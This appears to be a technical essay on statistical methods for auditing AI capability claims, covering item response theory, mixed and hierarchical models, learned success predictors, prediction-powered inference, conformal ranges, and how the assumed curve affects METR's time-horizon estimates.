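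The savings are less certain when the claim is about accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Li and colleagues used ATLAS to estimate accuracy from 70 adaptively chosen tasks, and the estimates were off by 3.9 points on average. Estimates from 100 random tasks were off by 2.6 points, and 70 random tasks would probably have done better than ATLAS too. ATLAS did better on ARC, a set of science questions, where it was off by 3.4 points with 30 tasks and random selection would probably have been off by about 5. The form of the model also matters. Removing the floor parameter raised the error in the most demanding ARC test from 3.2 to 6.8 points, even though the test used more tasks. On WinoGrande, another test of common sense, removing it reduced the error from 4.8 to 2.5 points but nearly tripled the number of tasks.

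### Two systems that both score 50%

Suppose that system A succeeds on half of a set of tasks with difficulty 0, and system B succeeds on half of a different set with difficulty 1. Both have the same average score, 50%, despite the difference in difficulty. In the one-parameter model, a system's ability equals the difficulty of the tasks on which it succeeds half the time, so A's ability is 0 and B's is 1. B's expected success rate on A's tasks is then 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or 73%, although B never attempted them.

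This inference depends on the assumption of a single ability. The difficulties are estimated from other systems that attempted both sets, so the higher value for B's set means only that it was harder for those systems. The model assumes that it is harder for B by the same amount. If A's tasks are in Fortran and B's are in Python, and B has hardly seen any Fortran, B might fail nearly all of A's tasks, and its results so far would not show this.

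The logistic curve and the discrimination then determine the exact figure. If every task had a discrimination of 2 instead of 1, the prediction would be 88%, and with a discrimination of 0.5 it would be 62%. The precision of the prediction depends on how many tasks B attempted. With 100 tasks, B's estimated ability would have a standard error of 0.2, and a 95% interval for its success on A's tasks would run from about 65% to 80%. That interval accounts for chance in B's results but not for the possibility that Fortran needs a different ability.

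### Mixed models and NIST's comparison

A mixed model is a regression in which each task, or each group of tasks, has its own randomly varying effect. The simplest logistic version, for system s and task i, is:

log-odds of success = βₛ + uᵢ, where uᵢ follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ

βₛ is the system's overall level. The task effect uᵢ is positive for an easy task and negative for a hard one. With ability in place of βₛ and difficulty in place of −uᵢ, this is the one-parameter model again, except that the mixed model treats the tested tasks as draws from a population of tasks. Defence testers use the same device for results that resemble each other because they come from the same day. According to *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation*, it lets them draw conclusions that go beyond the days they observed.

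The analyst calculates generalized accuracy by averaging the success probability over the bell curve of task effects. In the audit of the 80% claim, a mean of 83% and a between-task variance of 0.08 correspond to a β of about 3.8 and a σ of about 3.6. A task of average difficulty then has a 98% chance of success. The average is only 83% because the system is more likely to fail than succeed on about one task in seven. The analyst assumes that task effects in the pool follow a bell curve, and the auditor's random draw doesn't make that assumption true.

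Keller and colleagues tried this approach on simulated data and on 22 frontier systems. The systems answered three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (science), BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning problems) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). According to NIST's announcement, three methods gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy: a simple average, a refined average that uses repeated attempts, and a mixed model. The simple average had the widest confidence intervals and the mixed model the narrowest. NIST adds that the mixed model must be "well specified", meaning that its assumptions match how the data arose.

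That condition could decide the auditor's verdict on the 80% claim. Her lower limit was 0.794, and an interval 16% narrower would have raised it to 0.80. She would then pass the system because of the mixed model's assumptions. The agreement between the estimates doesn't settle whether she should trust the narrower interval, because one method could still understate the uncertainty. Since nobody knows the true generalized accuracy on real benchmarks, only a simulation can show how often the intervals contain it, and the analyst decides how the simulated data are generated.

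Mixed models also give information that an average can't. NIST used one to separate variation between tasks from variation within them, and so found the contrast between the table problems and the logical arguments. The estimated difficulties showed that chemistry questions were harder for these systems than physics or biology questions. An unexpectedly high difficulty can also be a sign of a faulty question.

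### Partial pooling

Evaluation results usually have several layers: attempts belong to tasks, tasks to benchmarks, and benchmarks to domains such as coding or reasoning. Some layers contain very few results, since a single attempt at a long task can cost hundreds of dollars. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, present a framework from the UK AI Security Institute for such data, including evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. It relies on partial pooling, a compromise between estimating every group separately and treating all groups as identical:

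1. Give each group j its own success probability pⱼ, and treat its number of successes as a binomial count.
2. Convert each pⱼ to log-odds, and assume that the groups' log-odds come from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ.
3. State in advance how plausible different values of μ and σ are. These statements are called priors.
4. Use a computer to draw thousands of combinations of μ, σ and all the pⱼ that are plausible given the data and the priors. The spread of the draws expresses the uncertainty.

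Each group's estimate moves from its own result towards the common mean. With μ and σ fixed, a good approximation is:

pooled log-odds = w × the group's own log-odds + (1 − w) × μ, where w = σ² / (σ² + s²)

Here s is the standard error of the group's own log-odds, which is large when the group has few results. Suppose a system's typical success rate across kinds of task is 83%, but it succeeds on only half of the database tasks. The pooled estimate for database tasks depends on how many there were, and on σ:

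| Spread between groups (σ) | Estimate from 12 tasks | Estimate from 120 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82% | 77% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 55% |
| 2 | 53% | 50% |

If the bell curve describes the groups well, these estimates will on average be closer to the truth than the raw percentages. But if databases are a weak spot, pooling hides it, so the method is poorly suited to testing a claim that the system meets a minimum on every kind of task. In a small sample, the prior for σ can largely determine the result. Luettgau and colleagues use a prior for the spread between domains that treats values above 0.2 as unlikely. This hardly matters in their first example, which has a lot of data, but it would matter a lot with a dozen tasks per group. They recommend checking beforehand whether the priors imply sensible results, and point out that critics can at least see a stated prior and dispute it.

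In that first example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic system from 2024, solved 47% of 1,257 coding tasks and 84% of 6,768 reasoning tasks. The average over all the tasks is about 78%, mostly because there were more reasoning tasks. The hierarchical model estimates overall performance at roughly two thirds, halfway between the two domains. Luettgau and colleagues regard the higher figure as an overestimate, but it is the right one for a claim about that collection of tasks, while the midpoint suits a claim that weighs coding and reasoning equally.

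In a second example, the same system and OpenAI's GPT-4o attempted four benchmarks. The intervals in the paper show clear differences on two of them, the same two where conventional tests found significant differences. This is expected because each of the two has at least a thousand tasks, and the statistical model barely moves estimates for such large groups towards the common mean. However, the UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* web page describes the model as finding no meaningful difference where conventional tests found significant ones.

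The claim about small samples therefore needs support from elsewhere. Simulations by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova offer some support, because a Bayesian model of task families did well in them when the standard intervals failed. One rule in HiBayES is unsafe in small samples. Under this rule, two systems count as performing equally well if one's interval lies entirely inside the other's. A system tested on five tasks would have an interval wide enough to contain those of many better and worse systems.

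### Choosing between models

HiBayES compares statistical models using WAIC, an information criterion that estimates how well a model would predict new results by rewarding fit to the data and penalising flexibility. In the third example, Luettgau and colleagues applied HiBayES to results from GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents, with ten attempts per task. The results covered four systems from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of them at several levels of reasoning effort. On most tasks, the systems either always succeeded or always failed.

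An ordinary binomial model fits such data badly because it predicts more tasks with intermediate success rates than there are. In a beta-binomial model, each task's success rate comes from a flexible distribution that can cluster near 0 and 1. The beta-binomial model had a better WAIC than both a binomial model with the same predictors and a simpler binomial model that left out reasoning effort. Luettgau and colleagues take this as evidence that reasoning effort matters. However, the beta-binomial model differs from the simpler one in both its distribution and its inclusion of reasoning effort, so its advantage could come entirely from the distribution. Their estimates of the effect are better evidence, with more effort helping OpenAI's o3-mini at every level of difficulty and its o1 on all but the hard tasks.

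WAIC ranks only the models the analyst has thought of. The best of three models may still be badly wrong, so she also needs checks that compare a model directly with the data.

### Checks of fit and what they miss

A posterior predictive check tests whether the fitted model could plausibly have produced the observed results. The analyst draws plausible parameter values, simulates a complete set of results from them, calculates a summary, and repeats this many times. Suppose the system in the running example solved 140 of its 200 tasks on all four attempts. A model that gives every attempt the same 83% chance of success would produce about 95 such tasks, and almost never more than 120, so the model fails the check. If the summary had been the overall success rate, the same model would have passed, because it reproduces the 83% rate. A check reveals only the faults that affect the chosen summary.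 Luettgau and colleagues mention these checks but don't carry one out.

The standard check on the independence assumption is Yen's Q3. For every system and task, the analyst subtracts the predicted probability of success from the actual result to get a residual, then correlates the residuals for each pair of tasks across systems. If ability explains everything the two tasks have in common, the correlation should be near zero. A high correlation means that systems which do unexpectedly well on one task tend to do so on the other.

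The analyst needs a threshold for what counts as high. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) describes setting it by simulating data from the fitted model, where independence holds by construction, and running the entire analysis on them. The threshold is the value that 5% of the simulated pairs exceed. With 200 tasks there are 19,900 pairs, so an analyst should expect about 1,000 flags even when nothing is wrong. Flags can also come from poor estimation. In *The Course Difficulty Analysis Cookbook* (2025), a study of university grades, a model with several abilities still flagged an average of 46 of the 190 pairs of courses in data simulated with two abilities.

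A flag also does not show why the residuals of two tasks are correlated. The tasks may be near-duplicates, but *AI Cartography* (2026) shows that differences between systems can also produce this correlation. For example, if some systems misread a certain answer format, all the tasks in that format will have correlated residuals. An analyst can also correlate the residuals of two systems across tasks, as *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) does for one of its measures of shared failures. Systems that fail together provide less evidence about difficulty than the same number of systems that fail independently.

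Li and colleagues report reassuring values of Q3. Across five benchmarks, the average was close to zero, and at most 2.1% of task pairs exceeded a common threshold of 0.20. But before fitting the model, they had removed tasks whose results barely correlated with the systems' total scores. This filtering is sensible when building an efficient test of one ability. It also removes the tasks most likely to depend on a different ability, so the good fit applies to the remaining tasks, not the original benchmarks.

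Q3 also needs results from many systems, and an auditor usually has only one under test. She can use difficulty estimates that fit earlier systems well, but the same tasks may not be hard for the new system. She should at least compare its results with the predictions for easy, medium and hard tasks. The estimates don't suit the new system if it fails many tasks they rate as easy, and even if its results match the predictions, the estimates may still be wrong for kinds of task that she didn't include.

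Even a model that passes every check may measure something other than the ability it is named for. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared the results of 53 systems on 56 benchmarks. In some cases, benchmarks with a similar task structure or score format correlated more strongly with each other than benchmarks meant to measure the same concept. A one-ability model could fit a set of multiple-choice reasoning tests very well because the systems differ in how they handle multiple-choice questions, and an auditor who labelled that ability "reasoning" would find no sign of the mistake in the residuals.

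## Predictors learned from data

An auditor can test a predictor without deciding which ability it measures or how that ability works. She fits it to one set of results, uses it to forecast success on tasks left out of the fitting, and then runs the system on those tasks. This held-out test exposes a bad predictor's errors, and if the forecasts are accurate, they are useful even if "coding" is really several abilities. Breiman made this argument for algorithmic modelling. It suits audits well because people who rely on a capability claim mostly want to know how the system will do on new tasks. However, the test supports forecasts only for tasks like the ones in it.

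### Building a predictor

A learned predictor, also called an assessor, is a program that uses past results to predict success on new tasks. *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2025) describes an assessor's training data as a table with one row for each pairing of a system and a task. The inputs in each row describe the system and the task, and the target is the result. A task's description might include its length and topic, or an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the task's text. If all the results come from one system, the table doesn't need to describe it.

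A learning algorithm then fits a rule that turns the descriptions into a probability of success. A common choice is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs. The rule doesn't use the system's answer to the new task, so the auditor can make a forecast without running the system on that task. She also doesn't need access to the system's internals. But the predictor forecasts whatever the grader recorded, so it reproduces any consistent grading mistakes.

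### Judging the forecasts

Discrimination is how well the forecasts separate successes from failures. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

A predictor is calibrated if its forecasts match how often the system succeeds, so the system should solve about 80% of the tasks with a forecast of 80%. To calculate the expected calibration error, an analyst sorts the forecasts into bins, finds the gap between the average forecast and the success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of tasks in each bin.

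A predictor can have a perfect AUROC of 1 and still give nearly useless probabilities. *100 instances is all you need* (Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo, 2024) gives the example of a predictor that assigns 0.51 to every success and 0.49 to every failure.

The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average of (forecast − result)², where the result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so lower is better. The predictor with forecasts of 0.51 and 0.49 gets 0.24. In the audit of the 80% claim, forecasting 83% for every attempt would get 0.141, although such forecasts don't discriminate at all. If the true probability of success is p and the forecast is q, the expected Brier score is:

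p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The second term is smallest when q equals p, so nobody can improve the expected score by exaggerating. Statisticians call a score with this property proper. The first term is due to chance, and no predictor can remove it. It averages 0.061 in the running example, so a useful predictor would score between 0.061 and 0.141.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues studied twenty prediction problems and found that training a predictor on the score its users care about isn't always best. For example, training on the logarithmic score, which heavily penalises confident mistakes, could improve results on the quadratic score, a rescaled version of the Brier score.

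### General scales

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) built predictors from inputs that people can interpret. They wrote 18 rubrics that rate how much a task demands of a system, on scales from 0 to "5 or more". Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two rate how unusual the task is and how much work it involves. A nineteenth input measures how hard the answer is to guess. An AI system applied the rubrics to 16,108 tasks of 63 kinds from 20 benchmarks.

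For each of 15 systems, the researchers trained a random forest on the 19 ratings. They compared it with a random forest trained on word embeddings and with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open system that they fine-tuned to predict success from the question's text. Training the forest on the ratings took 4 seconds for each system, while fine-tuning Llama took 300 hours.

They tested all three predictors on familiar kinds of task, on kinds left out of the training data, and on entire benchmarks left out of it. The table gives averages over the 15 systems, weighted towards the more accurate ones, with the calibration error in percentage points in brackets:

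| Test tasks | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds | 0.84 (1.1) | 0.81 (3.2) | 0.84 (4.3) |
| New kinds | 0.81 (2.2) | 0.74 (4.7) | 0.79 (7.5) |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 (3.7) | 0.48 (11.4) | 0.69 (12.1) |

On familiar tasks, the ratings discriminated no better than the fine-tuned Llama but were much better calibrated. Some of that discrimination probably came from distinguishing easy benchmarks from hard ones, which a list of past averages could also do. The ratings had a clearer advantage on new benchmarks, where forecasts from word embeddings were slightly worse than guessing.

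The averages conceal a large difference between systems. From familiar tasks to new benchmarks, the AUROC of the ratings forest fell from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o, but from 0.85 to 0.71 for OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers. Systems of that kind are now the more important ones to audit. Zhou and colleagues blame the decline on gaps in the training data, which lacked many combinations of demands and had few very hard tasks. They expect better coverage to restore accuracy, but they haven't tested this. (*Nature* published a later version of the study in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*. The figures here come from the version of March 2025.)

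Even the best of these predictors isn't accurate enough to settle the 80% claim without new tests. The auditor's observed rate is only 3 points above the threshold, and the error in an average forecast can be as large as the calibration error, which was 5.8 points for GPT-4o on new benchmarks.

### Forecasts for a system after 100 tests

Training a separate predictor for each system requires thousands of results from that system. In 2024, Pacchiardi and colleagues tried to reduce this to about 100. They trained a single predictor on the results of many older systems, and described each system by its successes and failures on the same 100 reference tasks. To predict a new system's performance on a task, an auditor runs the system on the reference tasks and enters the results along with a description of the new task.

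The researchers tested 14 OpenAI systems on one collection of 37,529 reasoning tasks. They trained on results from GPT-3.5 and its predecessors and forecast the results of four versions of GPT-4. The other collection covered 4,285 tasks and 30 systems from various companies. On familiar kinds of task, the shared predictor was nearly as good as predictors trained on the new system's own results. Choosing the reference tasks at random worked about as well as more elaborate selection methods.

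On unfamiliar kinds of task, all the methods did worse and none was consistently best. In some tests, even a predictor trained on more than 20,000 results from the new system did poorly. More results from the same system therefore don't make up for kinds of task missing from the training data, at least when the predictor's inputs are embeddings. The shared predictor also depends on the new system struggling with similar tasks to older ones, which becomes more doubtful as systems get stronger.

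### The Melting Pot comparison

*Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared learned predictors with an explicit model of ability on the same data. The data came from a contest on Melting Pot, a set of simulated social situations in which AI agents encounter other agents. The organisers scored entries from 23 teams in 51 scenarios and labelled each scenario with the cooperative demands it made, such as reciprocity or following conventions. Tešić and colleagues kept seven of the 16 demands, after removing duplicates and any demand that was associated with higher scores.

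The explicit model, a measurement layout, calculates an entry's expected score in a scenario as the product of seven factors, one per demand. Each factor is the entry's ability θ for that demand if the demand is present, or the entry's base rate ρ if it is absent. Because the factors are multiplied, strength in one ability can't fully make up for weakness in another. The learned predictors, which used the same seven labels, were a linear regression, XGBoost (which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it) and tabPFN, a neural network for small tables.

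XGBoost and tabPFN predicted slightly better than the measurement layout, which did about as well as the linear regression. For most entries, every method did better than always predicting the entry's average score. The exceptions were among the low-scoring entries, and for several others no method predicted well. Tešić and colleagues note that XGBoost and tabPFN can capture interactions between demands, which may explain their advantage.

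The predictors were probably tested mostly on scenarios that were also in the training data. Each entry had up to 16 scores per scenario, and the researchers appear to have divided individual scores, not whole scenarios, between the training and test data. If so, nearly every scenario was in both, and a flexible predictor could do well by reproducing the average score for each combination of demands. The result is good evidence about forecasting further runs in known conditions, but not about which approach extrapolates better.

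The explicit model could also predict a higher score when a demand was present, although demands are supposed to make scenarios harder. Its formula includes a factor of ρ for each absent demand, so the expected score in a scenario with no demands is ρ⁷, not ρ, and a demand raises the expected score whenever θ is greater than ρ. This happened for one entry with an estimated ability of 0.97 for the role of visitor and a ρ of 0.84. A better formula might have closed the small gap.

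The measurement layout's forecasts were slightly worse, but it offered an explanation of why entries scored well. The top entries had high base rates, and some lower-scoring entries had higher estimates for reciprocity and following conventions. Tešić and colleagues suspect that leading teams did well mainly in scenarios that didn't reward cooperation. If so, a high score in the contest may not be good evidence that an agent is cooperative.

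### Correcting forecasts with a random sample

An auditor doesn't have to choose between forecasting and random sampling. She can make a forecast for every task in the pool, run the system on a random sample, and use the sample to correct the forecasts:

estimate = mean forecast over the pool + mean of (observed − forecast) over the sample

This estimate is unbiased however poor the predictor is, as long as the auditor fixed the forecasts before drawing the sample. If the pool's true success rate is P and its mean forecast is F, then over many random draws the observed scores average P and the forecasts for the sampled tasks average F. The correction therefore averages P − F, and adding it to F gives P. If the predictor in the running example gave every task 95%, the auditor would observe 83%, correct by −12 points, and get 83%, the same estimate she would have had without the predictor.

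A good predictor helps correct for a sample that is unusually easy or hard. Suppose the system succeeds on 83% of the sampled tasks, and the forecasts average 86% over the whole pool. If the forecasts also average 86% over the sample, the estimate is 0.86 + (0.83 − 0.86) = 83%. If they average 88% over the sample, the sampled tasks were easier than the pool as a whole, and the estimate drops to 0.86 + (0.83 − 0.88) = 81%.

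*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) presented the method under that name and extended it to other quantities, such as medians and regression coefficients. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) confirmed in simulations that the method's intervals contain the true value as often as they should. An earlier method's intervals did so only under very strong assumptions, such as a perfect predictor.

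For averages, however, *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that the formula is identical to an estimator that survey statisticians published in 1976. They had information such as census records for a whole population and measured the outcome only in a sample. Their guarantee came from drawing the sample at random, as the auditor's does. Angelopoulos and colleagues' framework usually treats the whole pool as a sample from a larger population. An auditor with a complete list of tasks doesn't need that assumption, because she can calculate the mean forecast over the pool exactly.

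### The 80% claim again

Random sampling alone gave the auditor a standard error of 0.0218 and a lower limit of 0.794, just short of the claim. Suppose she also has a predictor whose forecasts have a correlation of 0.7 with the tasks' true success probabilities. It accounts for 0.7² = 49% of the between-task variance, which drops from 0.08 to 0.0408. It can't predict the luck of individual attempts, so the within-task term stays the same:

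variance of the estimate = 0.0408/200 + 0.0611/800 = 0.00028

The standard error is now 0.0167. If the estimate is still 83%, the lower limit is 0.83 − 1.645 × 0.0167 = 0.802, and the claim passes. A plain random sample would need about 340 tasks, with four attempts each, to match this precision. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which describes software for such audits, calls this number of tasks the effective sample size.

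The claim passes narrowly. It would fail at any estimate below about 82.8%, and the correction for easy or hard tasks would typically move the estimate by a percentage point or more in either direction. The auditor must therefore commit to the predictor before she sees the results. If she calculated both limits and reported the better one, a false claim would have two chances to pass.

A correlation of 0.7 is also optimistic. By a rough conversion that assumes bell-shaped forecasts, it corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.88 in this example, the best result for any system in the general-scales study. The correlation must be at least 0.6 to support the claim. With an AUROC of 0.75, the average on new benchmarks, the correlation would be about 0.45 and the lower limit would be 0.797, so the claim would fail.

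The calculation assumes that the forecasts are well calibrated. If they were unrelated to the results but varied as much as the true probabilities, the formula would double the between-task variance and raise the standard error to 0.0296. The remedy is to give the forecasts a weight λ:

estimate = mean observed score + λ × (mean forecast over the pool − mean forecast over the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the earlier formula, and a weight of 0 ignores the predictor. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any weight chosen in advance, and that with the right weight its variance is never larger than the plain sample's. Calculating the weight from the audited sample introduces a small bias, which disappears as the sample grows. Mozer identifies this version, too, with an established survey method, the generalized regression estimator.

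According to a rule of thumb in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), a predictor that accounts for a given share of the variation in results reduces the number of tests needed by about the same share. With one attempt per task, the auditor needed about 970 tasks for a system with a true rate of 83% to have an 80% chance of passing. The predictor accounts for 28% of the variation in single attempts, so with it she would need about 700.

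### Conditions on the correction

If the auditor trains the predictor on the sampled tasks, its errors on those tasks will look too small and the interval will be too narrow. To avoid this, she can divide the sample into parts and forecast each part with a predictor trained on the others. In simulations, *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) got narrower and more stable intervals with this method than by setting aside some of the results only for training.

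The usual interval also relies on a normal approximation. The planning formulas become unreliable with fewer than 20 tested tasks, and a very good predictor can make the interval unreliable even in larger samples. If every forecast in the sample is exactly right, the estimated standard error is zero, as it is for a system that gets 20 out of 20. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's betting method would avoid this because the differences between scores and forecasts have known bounds.

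The sampling plan also matters. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most applications to AI evaluation assume earlier results don't influence which cases are tested next, though newer versions relax this assumption. These applications typically combine an AI grader's marks with a smaller number of human marks, but the arithmetic is the same. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* lists handling tasks that come in families as an extension that still needs work.

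A single correction for the whole pool can leave the forecasts wrong for parts of it. Mozer shows that when prediction errors differ between groups, a shared correction biases comparisons between the groups, and a larger sample doesn't help. Suppose the forecasts are accurate for Python but 20 points too high for Fortran, which makes up a tenth of the pool. The shared correction of −2 points makes the estimate for the pool right but leaves the forecast for Fortran 18 points too high. Testing a claim about Fortran therefore requires a separate sample of Fortran tasks.

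### Ranges for single tasks

A customer may care about one particular task more than the average. Conformal prediction turns any predictor's forecasts into ranges that contain the actual result with a chosen frequency, such as 90%:

1. The auditor draws 99 tasks at random that played no part in training, and runs the system on them.
2. She works out how far each score was from its forecast, and sorts the 99 errors by size.
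3. For a new task, she reports the forecast plus or minus the 90th smallest error.

If the new task is drawn from the same pool by the same random process, its error is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it falls within the range at least 90% of the time. This holds for any predictor, but an inaccurate one gives wide ranges.

The new task must be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every order of the 100 tasks was equally likely. Tasks drawn at random from one pool meet this condition, but Fortran tasks that arrive after a test on Python don't, and neither do next year's tasks if customers' needs have changed. Even within one pool, the 90% is an average. If a tenth of the pool is Fortran and the rest is Python, the ranges could contain the result for 94% of Python tasks but only 54% of Fortran tasks. The ranges also don't estimate the system's average success rate, so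 they can't show whether the 80% claim is true.

### What do the forecasts measure?

Tešić and colleagues object that learned predictors don't capture capability, even though two of theirs were the most accurate. They hold that a capability belongs to the system and shouldn't depend on which tasks an evaluator chooses. The weights in a logistic regression can change with the mix of tasks, even if the system stays the same. A more flexible predictor may predict that a system will succeed at low and high levels of a demand but fail in between, which they consider unrealistic.

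This objection does not apply to a claim about a pool of tasks, such as the 80% claim, because the auditor can estimate how often the system succeeds without naming an ability. Irregular patterns can also be real. For example, a model in which more reasoning effort always helps would have ruled out GPT-6 Astra's results on the Standard harness. Explicit models also do not settle what a score measures, as Jo and Wilson's conflicting estimates of social reasoning show.

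The objection is much stronger against a claim that a system "can reason". Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues try to answer it by giving the inputs names. If a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, they predict failure and explain it by the shortfall on the second scale. They call this a causal explanation, which goes too far. In the data, systems fail more often on tasks with high ratings, but tasks that demand more reasoning may also differ in ways the ratings miss. The researchers themselves attribute a good part of the predictability to how unusual a task is, how much work it involves and how easy the answer is to guess, none of which is a cognitive ability.

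Predictions on held-out data can help an auditor choose between a statistical model that assumes one ability and a model that assumes several, but the abilities in the more accurate model may still be mislabeled. To test whether weak reasoning causes an AI system's failures, the auditor would need pairs of tasks that differ only in how much reasoning they require.

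## When the assumed curve is wrong

A misspecified statistical model, one whose assumptions don't match how the data arose, still gives the auditor an estimate and a confidence interval. The econometrician Halbert White worked out what such an estimate means in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982). Maximum likelihood chooses the parameter values that make the observed results most probable. If the true process belongs to the family of models that the analyst assumed, the estimates approach the true values as the data grow. If it doesn't, they approach the best-fitting member of the wrong family, the one with the smallest average value of:

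log(true probability of the result) − log(the model's probability of the result)

The best-fitting curve in the assumed family depends on how the auditor samples tasks, because the fit is averaged over the tasks she might draw as well as over their results. With enough data, the mix of tasks makes no difference to a correct model, since it fits every kind of task. If the model is wrong, fitting some tasks more closely means fitting others less well, and the most numerous tasks count most. White also showed that the usual standard errors are generally wrong when the model is wrong, and gave a formula that corrects them. The corrected interval describes the uncertainty about the best-fitting curve, which may be far from the truth however much data the auditor has.

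METR's time horizons are a good test case, because METR publishes its data and several analysts have refitted them with other curves.

### METR's model

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, at which an AI system succeeds half the time. METR's suite of January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software, which take people between a second and about 30 hours. They fall into about 80 families of similar tasks. For each system, METR assumes:

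P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the task's human time, h is the system's 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The formula is a logistic model with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. The horizon for any other success rate p follows from the same two numbers:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

With h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, the 80% horizon is 12 × (1/4)^(1/0.6), or about 71 minutes. These values are close to METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6.

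Alexander Barry of METR describes the fitting in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). Each system typically attempts each task eight times. METR finds the h and β that maximise the likelihood of the results, and gives each task a weight of one divided by the square root of its family's size, so that a family of 20 similar tasks doesn't dominate. For the confidence interval, METR uses a bootstrap:

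1. Draw families at random from the suite, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw tasks within each family in the same way, and then attempts within each task.
3. Recalculate the weights and fit the curve again.
4. Repeat many times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the horizons.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives this range as 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The range reflects chance in which tasks are in the suite, but every refit uses the same logistic curve, so it leaves out any error from assuming that curve.

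### How a better record lowers the estimate

Until March 2026, METR's software mistakenly penalized steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. A strong system succeeds on most of the suite, so its 50% point lies near the longest tasks in the data, and a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. When METR removed the penalty, the 50% horizons of recent systems dropped by up to 20%.

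Barry then showed that the logistic curve can cause a similar distortion without any mistake in the software. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes. When he changed all those failures to successes and refitted the curve, the system's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours.

This happens because a steep logistic curve predicts nearly 100% success on very easy tasks, and maximum likelihood heavily penalises confident mistakes. A failure that the curve gave a probability of 0.1% lowers the log-likelihood ten times as much as one it gave 50%. A few failures on easy tasks therefore favour a shallow curve. The suite has no tasks over 30 hours to constrain the curve at the other end, so the shallow curve reaches 50% at a longer task length.

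A made-up example with three task lengths reproduces the effect. The first two rows differ only in the system's success rate on the shortest tasks. The last two rows use the first row's success rates and change only the mix of tasks.

| Success at 7.5 minutes | Success at 1 hour | Success at 8 hours | Mix of tasks | Fitted 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 55% | equal numbers | 14 hours |
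| 99% | 85% | 55% | equal numbers | 9.5 hours |
| 90% | 85% | 55% | four times as many short tasks | 16 hours |
| 90% | 85% | 55% | four times as many 8-hour tasks | 12 hours |

The last two rows illustrate White's result. The system is the same in both, but the fitted horizon differs by a third because no logistic curve passes through all three success rates.

Thomas Kwa of METR acknowledges the general problem in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026). Two parameters can't fit the top and bottom of the success curve separately, so better results on tasks a system usually fails can lower its 80% horizon. He would prefer a spline, a flexible curve made of joined pieces, constrained so that success never rises with task length. METR had not used one, partly because the suite has too few tasks to estimate more than a couple of extra parameters and because it wanted a method people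 could easily understand.

### Other curves for the same data

Barry refitted the results with about a dozen alternatives. One multiplies the logistic probability by 0.995, so that even the easiest task carries some risk of failure. Another uses a Cauchy curve, which approaches 100% much more slowly. Some assume no formula and smooth the observed success rates. He also tried a logistic curve with the same slope for all systems, so that they differ only in their horizons.

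For recent systems, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Most choices stayed inside METR's confidence intervals, which Barry calls very wide. This gives some support to the published ranges, but a verdict that depends on a threshold can still change with the curve. Suppose a developer claims a 50% horizon of at least 10 hours for Opus 4.6. METR's estimate is 12 hours, but Barry's noise-adjusted figures imply about 8.4 hours under the common-slope curve. An auditor who presumes the claim false would reject it in either case, since METR's interval starts at 5.3 hours. An auditor who goes by the best estimate would accept the claim under METR's curve and reject it under the common-slope curve.

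The choice of curve may matter less for comparisons between systems. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming problems and compared that method with a model in which success decays exponentially with human time. The two produced similar rankings and horizons of the same order of magnitude.

### Which curve predicts best

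Barry compared the curves on held-out data. For each system and each family of tasks, he fitted each curve without that system's attempts at the family, then used it to forecast those attempts. He left out whole families because related tasks are so similar that results on one would reveal results on the others. The logistic curve with a common slope did best on both squared error and likelihood. Several others did nearly as well, including METR's own curve and a smoother with no fixed formula.

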